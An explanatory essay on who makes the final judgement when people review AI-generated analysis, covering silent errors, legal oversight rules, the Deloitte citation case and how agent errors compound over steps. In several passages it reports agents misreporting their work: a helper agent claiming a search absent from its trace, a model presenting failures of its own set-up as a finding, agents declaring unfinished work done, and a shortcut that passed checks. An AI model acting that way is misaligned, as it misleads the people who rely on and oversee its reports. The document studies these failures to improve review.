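# Human review of AI-generated analysis: who makes the final judgement and how unchecked errors compound

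## What reviewing AI-generated analysis involves

Reviewing AI-generated analysis means checking an AI system's analytical work before anyone relies on it. Analytical work turns evidence into a conclusion someone will act on, such as an estimate of a market's size, a financial model of a company, a statistical report, or a memo recommending one supplier over another. Booking a flight is not analysis in this sense, because it does not end in a claim about the world. If the work has no effect until a reviewer approves it, the process has a human in the loop.

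The work that reaches reviewers has changed considerably since 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions with a few paragraphs. In November 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, to launch a business for him. Mollick (2026) recounts in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are planning, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. He writes that he would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. The evaluation organisation METR scores a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. On its original plot, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom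 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR updated the work in November 2026, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in AI research are still growing fast and are getting harder to measure.

Results are weaker where the work depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The research group Epoch AI tried models on jobs its employees do and graded the output as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the criteria on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task had a person submitted it. Epoch had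 already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard. So a reviewer in late 2026 should expect long, competent, mostly correct work with some mistakes.

### Agents, steps, contexts and traces

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search, code and files. A step is one action by the agent whose result later actions rely on, such as opening a document or running a short program. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output, including the instructions, the pages it has opened and the results of its earlier steps. The trace is the step-by-step record of what the agent did, and is the closest thing a reviewer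 has to a colleague's working papers.

In an invented example, a maker of industrial cooling equipment wants to build a plant near its customers, who use a lot of electricity. It gives an AI agent the annual filings of 40 companies and asks for a ten-page memo that estimates electricity use by region and recommends a site. The agent takes 20 steps.

| Steps | Stage | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
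| 1–3 | Collecting | Opens the 40 filings, notes each company and reporting year, finds the pages on electricity |
| 4–7 | Extracting | Copies each company's electricity use, the unit and the site locations into a table |
| 8–9 | Converting units | Puts every figure into gigawatt-hours |
| 10–12 | Joining | Matches sites to regions and merges the tables |
| 13–15 | Modelling | Estimates use for companies that report none, totals each region, ranks the regions |
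| 16–17 | Charting | Draws the regional charts |
| 18–20 | Writing | Drafts the memo, the recommendation and the summary |

Suppose one filing gives a company's use as 900 terajoules. Since 3.6 terajoules make one gigawatt-hour, the correct entry is 250 gigawatt-hours, but at step 8 the agent treats the 900 as gigawatt-hours. This raises the total for the company's region, the North, from 1,400 gigawatt-hours to 2,050. The North now ranks ahead of the South, at 1,800, and the memo recommends a site in the North. This is a compounding error, meaning one that later steps build on. Someone reading only the ten pages would find nothing odd, because the totals add up, the chart matches them, and the recommendation follows from the chart. The mistake is visible in the trace, where step 8 left a figure in terajoules unchanged.

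### Why a wrong analysis can look right

When an agent writes software, some checking is automatic. If the program fails, the agent reads the error message and tries again. Bock, in *The trap of data analysis*, argues that data analysis has no equivalent. A program that counts the bottom two answers on a survey scale instead of the top two runs without an error message, as does one that uses the wrong weight or filters the wrong group. Common sense catches only some of these mistakes. If a report gives a brand's market share as 21% when it is really 12%, the client may have no way to tell, because they commissioned the study to find out. Bock's company sells analysis software, so he has a stake in the argument, but the measurements mostly support it.

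A silent error leaves the output looking complete and raises no warning. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) counted the silent errors Claude Sonnet 5 made on thirty questions, such as the size of the gap between female and male unemployment. All of them could be answered with data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and the model had to write a program that fetched the data and calculated the answer. Necula ran each question three times under each of four conditions, and counted an answer as exact only if the program ran and the dataset, filters, shape, values and unit were all correct.

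| What the model received | Programs that ran (of 90) | Exact answers (of 90) | Silently wrong, among those that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question, dataset name and output format | 71 | 25 | 65% |
| The same, plus a card explaining the dataset's codes | 69 | 46 | 33% |
| Card, up to three attempts, with error messages | 90 | 69 | 23% |
| Card, up to three attempts, no error messages | 87 | 69 | 21% |

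The card had its largest effect on wrong-filter errors, in which the model picked the wrong slice of data. These fell from 39 to 4. The error messages helped surprisingly little. A few more programs ran, but the number of exact answers was the same as when Necula simply sent the request again. That makes sense, since an error message describes how the code broke and doesn't show whether the code was computing the right quantity.

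Necula tested one model with its extended reasoning switched off, so the 21% can't be taken as the error rate of a top agent today. Part of the error in her first run also came from the marking, because the instructions didn't specify how to label rankings and units and the scoring program rejected answers that were otherwise correct. Once she specified the format, exact answers in the condition with error messages rose from 53% to 77%. Reviewers can also reject correct work when the original request was vague.

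Factory simulation shows the same pattern. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), agents built computer models of production systems, and 30 of the models ran properly but gave wrong answers. Checking that the models built and ran caught none of these, while checks on how they behaved flagged 16. Half of the 30 had the same mistake. The agent stopped two workstations for the operator's break but did not stop the operator, so the break counted as busy time. The behavioural checks could not detect a wrong time unit, because a model that uses the wrong unit throughout is internally consistent. Only a comparison with the specification can reveal that error, and the 900 terajoules in the memo pose much the same problem.

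An agent that checks its own work can still miss many errors. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited 580 failed runs of DS-STAR, a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its own plans. They found that 405 had delivered a wrong result that looked normal, with no sign of failure. They ran the agent on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so this rate may also not apply to the strongest models.

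The contrast with code has limits, because software can also run and be wrong. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) looked at coding agents whose repairs failed silently and found that an agent's five wrong repairs for a given task were nearly identical. The agent had misread the request in the same way each time. Getting the same answer from a rerun is therefore weaker evidence that an analysis is correct than a reviewer may think.

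### Five kinds of error

Researchers have drawn up detailed lists of errors in AI-generated analysis. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) derives 14 failure modes from about 1,000 reports that AI agents wrote from web searches. Fewer, broader categories, based on where the evidence of an error lies, are more useful to a reviewer. Most errors fall into five kinds: wrong input, wrong operation, unsupported claim, omission and poor judgement.

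When an input is wrong, the agent works from material that does not fit the question. *LifeSearch* (2026) describes agents that used current web data, which was accurate but unsuitable because the request set an earlier cutoff date. Agents can also take in wrong inputs when sources conflict. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), they may rely on early or prominent sources instead of cross-checking, and the unverified claim ends up in the final report.

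Even with good data, a wrong operation gives a wrong result. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) lists typical cases: merging two tables on the wrong column, setting a filter's boundary wrongly, and sorting in the wrong direction. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent was asked to put two top-five rankings side by side, but merged them without any rule for pairing the rows. It produced a tidy table of 25 rows that paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other.

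A claim can be true and still be unsupported if nothing the agent did backs it up. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) annotates a trace in which a helper agent reported that it had searched thoroughly and found a person who met a condition about seven talks, but the trace contained no such search. The main agent then treated the claim as verified and added further details as if it had confirmed them too.

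Omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has no sentence to question. In a task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It left out that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which matters a great deal if the sale is delayed.

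Poor judgement concerns how the agent interprets its results. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their text too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Hong and colleagues describe how it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. *DeepFact* (2026) lists a more familiar case, a report of a 50% gain on a base rate of 0.2%.

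All five could occur in the electricity memo.

| Kind of error | In the memo | Where it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong input | The agent uses a company's 2023 filing where the request was for 2025 | The filing itself |
| Wrong operation | The agent enters 900 terajoules as 900 gigawatt-hours | The filing's unit, set against step 8 in the trace |
| Unsupported claim | The memo promises ample spare grid capacity in the North, which no filing mentions | The trace, which contains no source for it |
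| Omission | Six companies report no electricity use, and the memo does not disclose that their figures are estimates | The request and the full list of companies |
| Poor judgement | The memo recommends the North on a lead smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates | The argument, read by someone who knows the subject |

The categories in the table overlap. The terajoule mistake could be called a misread input, but the label matters little so long as the reviewer goes back to the filing. Errors in the last two rows are harder to review because the reviewer has to know what a good memo would have contained. Mollick's experience suggests that these make up a growing share of the errors that remain. When he had Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, his cross-checks turned up no major errors, but the first version was joyless and some readings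 of the poems did not account for Auden's own comments on them. The model flagged neither problem. This is one experienced user's impression, and the counts of wrong units and filters above are a reason to keep looking for simpler mistakes.

### In, on and over the loop

A person can oversee an agent's work in three ways. Someone in the loop approves each output, so a memo does not go to the board until the reviewer accepts it. Someone on the loop watches the agent work and can intervene, for instance by stopping the run at step 8. Someone over the loop sets the aims and reviews totals. For example, a head of research whose department produces two hundred such memos a month might see how many needed correcting but read few of them.

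*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which being in the loop and being on the loop differ in kind. The process cannot produce an output without the person in the loop, but it can run without the person on the loop, who can only correct or override what it produces. If a reviewer goes on holiday, for example, a memo will wait for them if they are in the loop but go out unchecked if they are on it.

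Neither position guarantees careful review. A person in the loop can approve a memo without reading it, or read it but approve it too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because writers use it to suggest safety without examining what the person does or achieves. The objection is fair, and it applies to any company policy that uses the phrase without explaining what the reviewer does.

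*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) analyses interviews with practitioners, who agreed almost unanimously that having people in the loop is the current default. Many expected people to move to being on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. Often there is no separate reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that chatbot providers tell users to check the answers and that agents ask users for approval as they work, so the user is also the overseer. In the example, the analyst who asked for the memo may be the only person who compares it with the filings.

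## Who makes and answers for the final judgement

The phrase "human in the loop" does not distinguish between four roles: producing the analysis, checking it against the evidence, deciding what to do with it, and answering for the result. Different people may hold these roles. The analyst who checks the electricity memo against the filings may have no say over where the plant goes, while the executive who chooses the site may never read the filings. The final judgement is the decision to accept, change or reject the work, and it should be made by whoever answers for the result.

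| Role | Who holds it for the memo | What the role involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producing | The agent, on the analyst's instructions | Turning 40 filings into a recommendation |
| Checking | The analyst | Comparing the memo with the filings and the trace |
| Deciding | The head of strategy | Accepting, changing or rejecting the recommendation |
| Answering | The head of strategy, and above her the company | Explaining a mistake, correcting it and bearing the cost |

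Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, draw a related distinction between a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. In their terms, the memo is a recommendation until the head of strategy adopts it, however firmly the agent words it.

One person can hold several roles. In a two-person firm, the analyst might check the AI's analysis, make the final judgement and answer for it, which is fine if she does all three. Errors get missed when each person assumes someone else has checked.

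Suppose the head of strategy opens the memo twenty minutes before the deadline for board papers. She reads the summary, checks that the chart matches the table, corrects a misspelt town and clicks "approve". The company's system records her sign-off with her name and the time. She assumes the analyst has checked the figures, but the analyst has only read the draft for sense, expecting someone more senior to review it properly. Nobody has opened the filing that contains the 900 terajoules figure, so the memo still puts the North 250 gigawatt-hours ahead of the South when it should be 400 behind.

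She could hardly have rejected the memo, because she had twenty minutes to review it and no copy of the trace, and her colleagues had already booked a visit to the northern site. The record shows human review, but nobody has judged whether the recommendation is right.

### What the rules require

The best-known legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must supply it in a form that people can oversee. Those people must be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system.

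These requirements cover what an overseer is able to do. Only one paragraph requires anyone to check a particular result. If a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as their face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until "at least two natural persons" have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

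*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act's focus on providers because a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause over-reliance. The criticism seems right, since no software company can stop a customer from sending a memo for approval twenty minutes before a deadline. The Act places a separate duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, says that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

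Most of the analysis in this field falls outside these duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under EU product law, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* includes employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields in that list. A system that ranks job applicants is much more likely to qualify than a memo ranking regions for a factory, which almost certainly would not.

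Even in the listed fields, a system can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exception does not apply if the system profiles people. The exception matters for analysis because a provider could describe much analytical work as preparation. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on the classification by 2 February 2026, but William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that a draft came out only on 19 May.

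The high-risk duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Lawyers in the United States have duties that do not depend on a risk category. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the association's model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. A lawyer who relies on a tool's output without an appropriate degree of "independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. How much checking is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and each state adopts its own binding rules.

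A commentary in the National Law Review objects that the opinion lets lawyers check a tool's output less if they have past experience with the tool, even though it elsewhere calls such tools "a rapidly moving target". Experience with a tool may not predict how it behaves after an update. A lawyer who remembers no mistakes may also have missed them by not checking closely enough.

Auditors have a more concrete rule in AS 1215, the documentation standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The standard, which long predates generative AI, requires working papers to allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions. The papers must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The rule does not bind a company writing an internal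 memo, but the head of strategy's approval would fall well short of it, because the system recorded her name and the time but nothing about the evidence she examined.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) gives the contract's value as A$439,000. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025.

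Someone at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had looked at the footnotes before delivery. Emails the department later released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" on 1 July. Three footnotes had links that led to error pages, and several more had links broken by a stray space. The list didn't include any questions about whether the cited works existed.

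On 22 August a journalist contacted the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations with a welfare academic's concerns about Deloitte's report. According to Storyboard18, Christopher Rudge identified the errors as hallucinations, or material made up by an AI model. The journalist's enquiry, which the department released with its later letters to Deloitte, listed two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that neither existed. The report cited one of them on five pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. A fourth work, by Terry Carney, was real but had the wrong title, and the academic complained that its argument did not fit Deloitte's use of it.

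Deloitte drafted a press statement that afternoon saying that it stood by its work and that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". The department declined to approve it. Five days later the journalist returned with a more serious problem. The report attributed two sentences to a federal judge in a case about welfare debt, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of her orders. The orders contained neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers. The report also misspelt the judge's name and gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration case.

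The department checked each reference. Many were accurate, and some had small errors, such as a misspelt author's name or the wrong report number. The official marked others "unable to locate" or "does not exist".

In September it emerged that Deloitte had told Australia's finance department that it used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, wrote to Deloitte on 8 September that the firm had never told her department that generative AI had caused the errors. She demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract.

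Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a review, and on 26 September the firm sent corrected documents and said in a letter that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The news site Region reported that the version published on 3 October corrected more than a dozen errors. Paoli (2025) reported the partial refund in *Fortune* four days later. On 14 October Joanne Gorton, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia, wrote to the department to apologise. In her letter, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

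Deloitte had a review process, and the department had read the draft closely enough to find stray spaces in web addresses, but it was an outsider who knew the literature who caught the errors, seven weeks after delivery. Deloitte answered for the failure with money and a public apology, though neither the apology nor the letters identify who should have checked the references. The firm's assurance that its findings still stand deserves some caution because its own risk officer directed the review.

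### Does a person have to decide?

People usually argue that a human should make the final decision because nobody can hold an AI system to account. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, point out that the law treats generative AI tools as property, which cannot incur duties, so accountability rests with people. It is less clear which people are accountable. Most often it is the organisation using the tool, but the developer may share responsibility if the tool is faulty, and so may whoever supplied bad data.

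This argument shows that somebody must answer for the work, but not that somebody must approve each piece of it. A company answers for its payroll software without a manager signing every payslip. The argument does give a good reason for the same person to make the decision and answer for it, because someone who will bear the consequences of choosing the wrong site has an incentive to ask about the figures.

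Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position from evidence in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a review of 74 studies on using AI to analyse public information and investigate cyber threats. More than twenty of the studies named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured its rate in a complete intelligence system, finding 4% under favourable conditions. The review concludes that analysts should, for now, remain responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. Better measurements could change that conclusion but would not affect the legal argument.

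Critics of nominal oversight reply that responsibility means little without the means to exercise it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh argue that companies give users pause buttons and approval prompts without enough knowledge of the system, sight of its actions or control over them. When something goes wrong, users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", a term from a 2019 article by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

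Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to measure how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they looked at how the agent had worked. With a different fly, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

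Checking how an agent reached its answer can be a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents had to find which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Passi and Singh warn that asking an agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading the log, because the explanation can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

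They recommend that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. In the memo, clicking on the North's total of 2,050 gigawatt-hours would show the entry of 900. Builders should also provide clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and choose what to show based on the task and the user, because showing everything overwhelms people. Deployers should make access to logs and independent review a condition of adopting a system, and define in advance what counts as an incident. They should also give overseers time and training, and specify who can halt an agent, require a rerun or contest an output. Teams and organisations need their own review procedures so that oversight does not depend on the individual user.

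The fieldwork is good evidence that inspection is difficult, but weaker evidence about blame, because the scientists were testing agents and nobody was holding them responsible for a failure. The Deloitte case does not fit the idea well either, because looking up a book in a library catalogue takes a few minutes, and the firm itself apologised and paid.

Tate and Yang describe a situation closer to a moral crumple zone, drawing on an industry panel they held for business students. A person with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject they know little about, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. The drafter used to do about 80% of the work, and now the reviewer does. Some reviewers cannot keep up and "let it go". If they resign, their replacements may be junior staff who trust the output more and sign faster. These are anecdotes, but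 the mechanism is plausible wherever managers count reports but not the hours spent reviewing them.

A different objection is that human decisions can make the work worse. Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no judgements and gets 95 right. If a reviewer reverses ten of them, of which three were wrong and seven were right, the total falls to 91. She avoids lowering the total only if at least half of her reversals correct errors. This gets harder as the model gets more accurate, because there are fewer errors to find. When the model is right 80% of the time, she has to be two and a half times better at finding errors than someone choosing at random. When it is right 95% of the time, she has to be ten times better.

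Models do sometimes have that kind of lead. Palmieri and colleagues cite a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. They also cite a test based on the work of security analysts, including writing reports, on which no model did the harder work to an acceptable standard. Models have improved greatly since then, but Epoch AI's results from November 2026 show a similar gap between test scores and finished work. Reviewers should therefore be wary of overruling a model on a narrow question it answers well, but less wary of overruling it on a whole memo.

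The arithmetic also applies only when the reviewer is setting her opinion against the model's. An analyst who opens the filing and sees "terajoules" next to the 900 has new evidence, and her correction is right however accurate the model is in general. A sensible policy would require anyone changing a figure to give a reason based on the evidence. The reviewer can also send the work back without substituting her own answer. If a company accepts a model's output on some kinds of question without individual review, the person who sets that policy has made the final judgement on every one of those outputs and should answer for it.

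### A test for whoever signs

Before signing, a person needs the authority to reject the work, time to check it, access to the evidence, and the competence to redo the critical part. Article 26 covers authority and competence, and Passi and Singh add time and access to the evidence. Someone who lacks any of the four can still click "approve", so it is worth testing each one separately.

Authority is easiest to judge from past behaviour. If the head of strategy has never sent a memo back, or if doing so would mean cancelling a visit that the chief executive has announced, her power to reject memos may be only formal.

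If it takes four minutes to find the electricity figure in a filing, note its unit and compare it with the agent's table, then checking 40 filings takes two hours and forty minutes. She could have checked five in the twenty minutes she had.

She needs the filings, the extracted table and the trace as evidence. The agent's summary of its work can't replace them, because it can repeat the mistake she is looking for.

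Competence means being able to redo the part the recommendation depends on. She should be able to convert the 900 terajoules herself, replace the wrong entry, and see that the North then ranks below the South, but she does not have to rebuild the whole model. If she cannot do this, someone who can should do it and put their name to that part.

When one of the four is missing and the deadline can't be extended, the signer should state in the sign-off what they actually did. "Compared the five largest companies' electricity figures with their filings; did not check site locations or the estimates for companies that report no figure" takes a few seconds to write. The board can then see how much checking was done before the recommendation, and the next reviewer can see where to start.

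## How errors multiply over the steps of an agent's work

The agent got only one of the electricity memo's twenty steps wrong, but the memo still recommended the wrong region. An agent that rarely makes mistakes can therefore produce flawed memos quite often, depending on the number of steps as well as the error rate at each step.

### The simple model

Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability p, a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, and nobody corrects any mistakes. Then two steps are both right with probability p × p, and all n steps are right with probability p^n.

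The same formula gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of making no errors drops to s. Setting p^n = s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so n = ln(s)/ln(p). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this number the horizon length in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, it is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right | Steps before the chance drops to 50% | Steps before the chance drops to 99% |
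| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 14 | Less than 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 | 10 |

A small improvement in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.9%, makes the horizon ten times as long because the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes. Sinha and colleagues argue that scores on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of work a model can finish keeps growing fast. Still, the agent would need to be right 99.95% of the time at each step, or make only one mistake in 2,000 steps, to have a 99% chance of producing a flawless 20-step memo.

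What counts as a step is partly a matter of choice. In the memo, converting the units can be counted as one step or as 40, one for each company's figure. If the agent converts each figure correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets all 40 right only 96% of the time. So a reviewer who is told that an agent is 99% accurate needs to know whether that means per figure, per step or per memo.

### Correlated, repaired and harmless errors

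Real mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose half of all memos are easy and the agent makes no mistakes on them, while on the other half it gets each step right 90% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is still 95%, but 56% of the memos have no mistakes, compared with 36% if every memo were equally hard. The flawed memos are worse, though, with an average of 2.3 mistakes each instead of 1.6.

METR has seen clustering of this sort in its tests, which run each task six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

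Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, make it possible to locate the clustering more precisely. Their benchmark has 136 sets of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each model every question six times. They then calculated the chance of getting one question right on one try, and the chance of getting all four questions in a set right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The two right-hand columns below show the results of applying the simple formula to the single-try score.

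| Model | One question, one try | Four questions, four tries each | If all 16 answers were independent | If only the four questions were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% | 91% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% | 69% |

The scores are fairly close to the last column. Asking the same question again adds little risk, because a model tends to get the same questions wrong each time. A new question, even a close variant of an old one, adds nearly as much risk as the formula predicts. Among the top twelve models, most sets with a failure had only one failed question out of four.

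The steps of a memo are different questions, so p^n (the chance that all n steps are correct if each is correct with probability p) is a better guide to a memo than to 20 reruns of one step. For the same reason, 39 correct conversions are weak evidence that the fortieth is correct if that company reports in a different unit. Different models can also share a weakness. In one set of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

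If an agent makes a mistake at 5% of steps but fixes half of its mistakes before they matter, the chance of a 20-step run with no uncorrected mistakes rises from 36% to 60%. Many mistakes in the memo would not affect its recommendation. The South's true lead over the North is 400 gigawatt-hours, so an error of 5 gigawatt-hours would put a wrong number in the table without changing which region ranks first. If half of the uncorrected mistakes are harmless in this way, the chance of a memo with no harmful mistake is 78%.

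*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by rereading it unless something external shows them where it is wrong. An error message shows an agent that a file is missing, but nothing contradicted the figure of 900 gigawatt-hours. The errors that reach a reviewer are therefore likely to be those that nothing flagged, and a high repair rate is little evidence of how easy they will be to find.

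Chen and colleagues also describe failures that the formula leaves out, in which agents lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift from the goal. If the memo's agent began by ranking regions on total electricity use and ended up ranking them on use per site, it could do every calculation correctly and still answer the wrong question.

The value of p depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. Chen and colleagues find that an agent's harness, the software that runs its tools, stores its notes and handles retries, often limits how long a task the agent can finish. A company can therefore change the error rate by replacing the harness and keeping the same model. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks, so the formula is best treated as a rough starting point.

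### Self-conditioning

The simple model also assumes that an agent is as accurate at step 20 as at step 1. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving a language model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the total was 40 and the next word was worth −15, the right answer was 25. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total means that the model made a mistake in something it was able to do.

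The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models released in 2025, with instructions to answer directly without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with constant accuracy would have about a 50% chance if it were right 95.5% of the time on each turn. Because Qwen3-32B started out almost perfect, its accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

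The drop in the model's accuracy over many turns had two likely causes. The context was getting longer, which can reduce accuracy whatever the text contains, and it was also filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and chose what share of them would be wrong. If the model still does worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 when the history is entirely correct, length is the cause. Any further drop with an equally long history that contains more errors comes from the errors.

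Sinha and colleagues found both effects. Length barely affected very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a history with no errors. But they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This effect is called self-conditioning, and making the models bigger did not eliminate it. The researchers suggest that it arises because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

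Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reason isn't clear, but their training rewards them for solving the task, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The set-up also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have handled each turn independently. Prompting an ordinary model to work step by step did not remove the effect.

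Sinha and colleagues tried three other remedies.

| Remedy | Result | Limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-verification: the model rechecks its previous total before each turn | Gemma3 did better early on and then collapsed sooner; the Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved | The checking used up the context, and the Qwen3 models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking |
| Majority voting: the model answers several times and the most common answer wins | A small gain for Gemma3 12B | With the same amount of generated text, voting did much less than reasoning |
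| Sliding window: the model sees only the most recent turns | A clear gain for Gemma3 12B, and larger with a shorter window | The latest total contains everything the next turn needs, which is rare in real work |

The sliding window would be risky for the memo. While collecting and estimating the figures, the agent finds that six companies do not report their electricity use. If this fact has dropped out of its context by the time it writes the summary, it may present its estimates for those companies as reported figures.

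A further test assigned numbers to words and measured how many of them a model could add up in a single answer and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's accuracy was constant, the horizon formula implies about one error in 9,750 additions. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reached no more than six.

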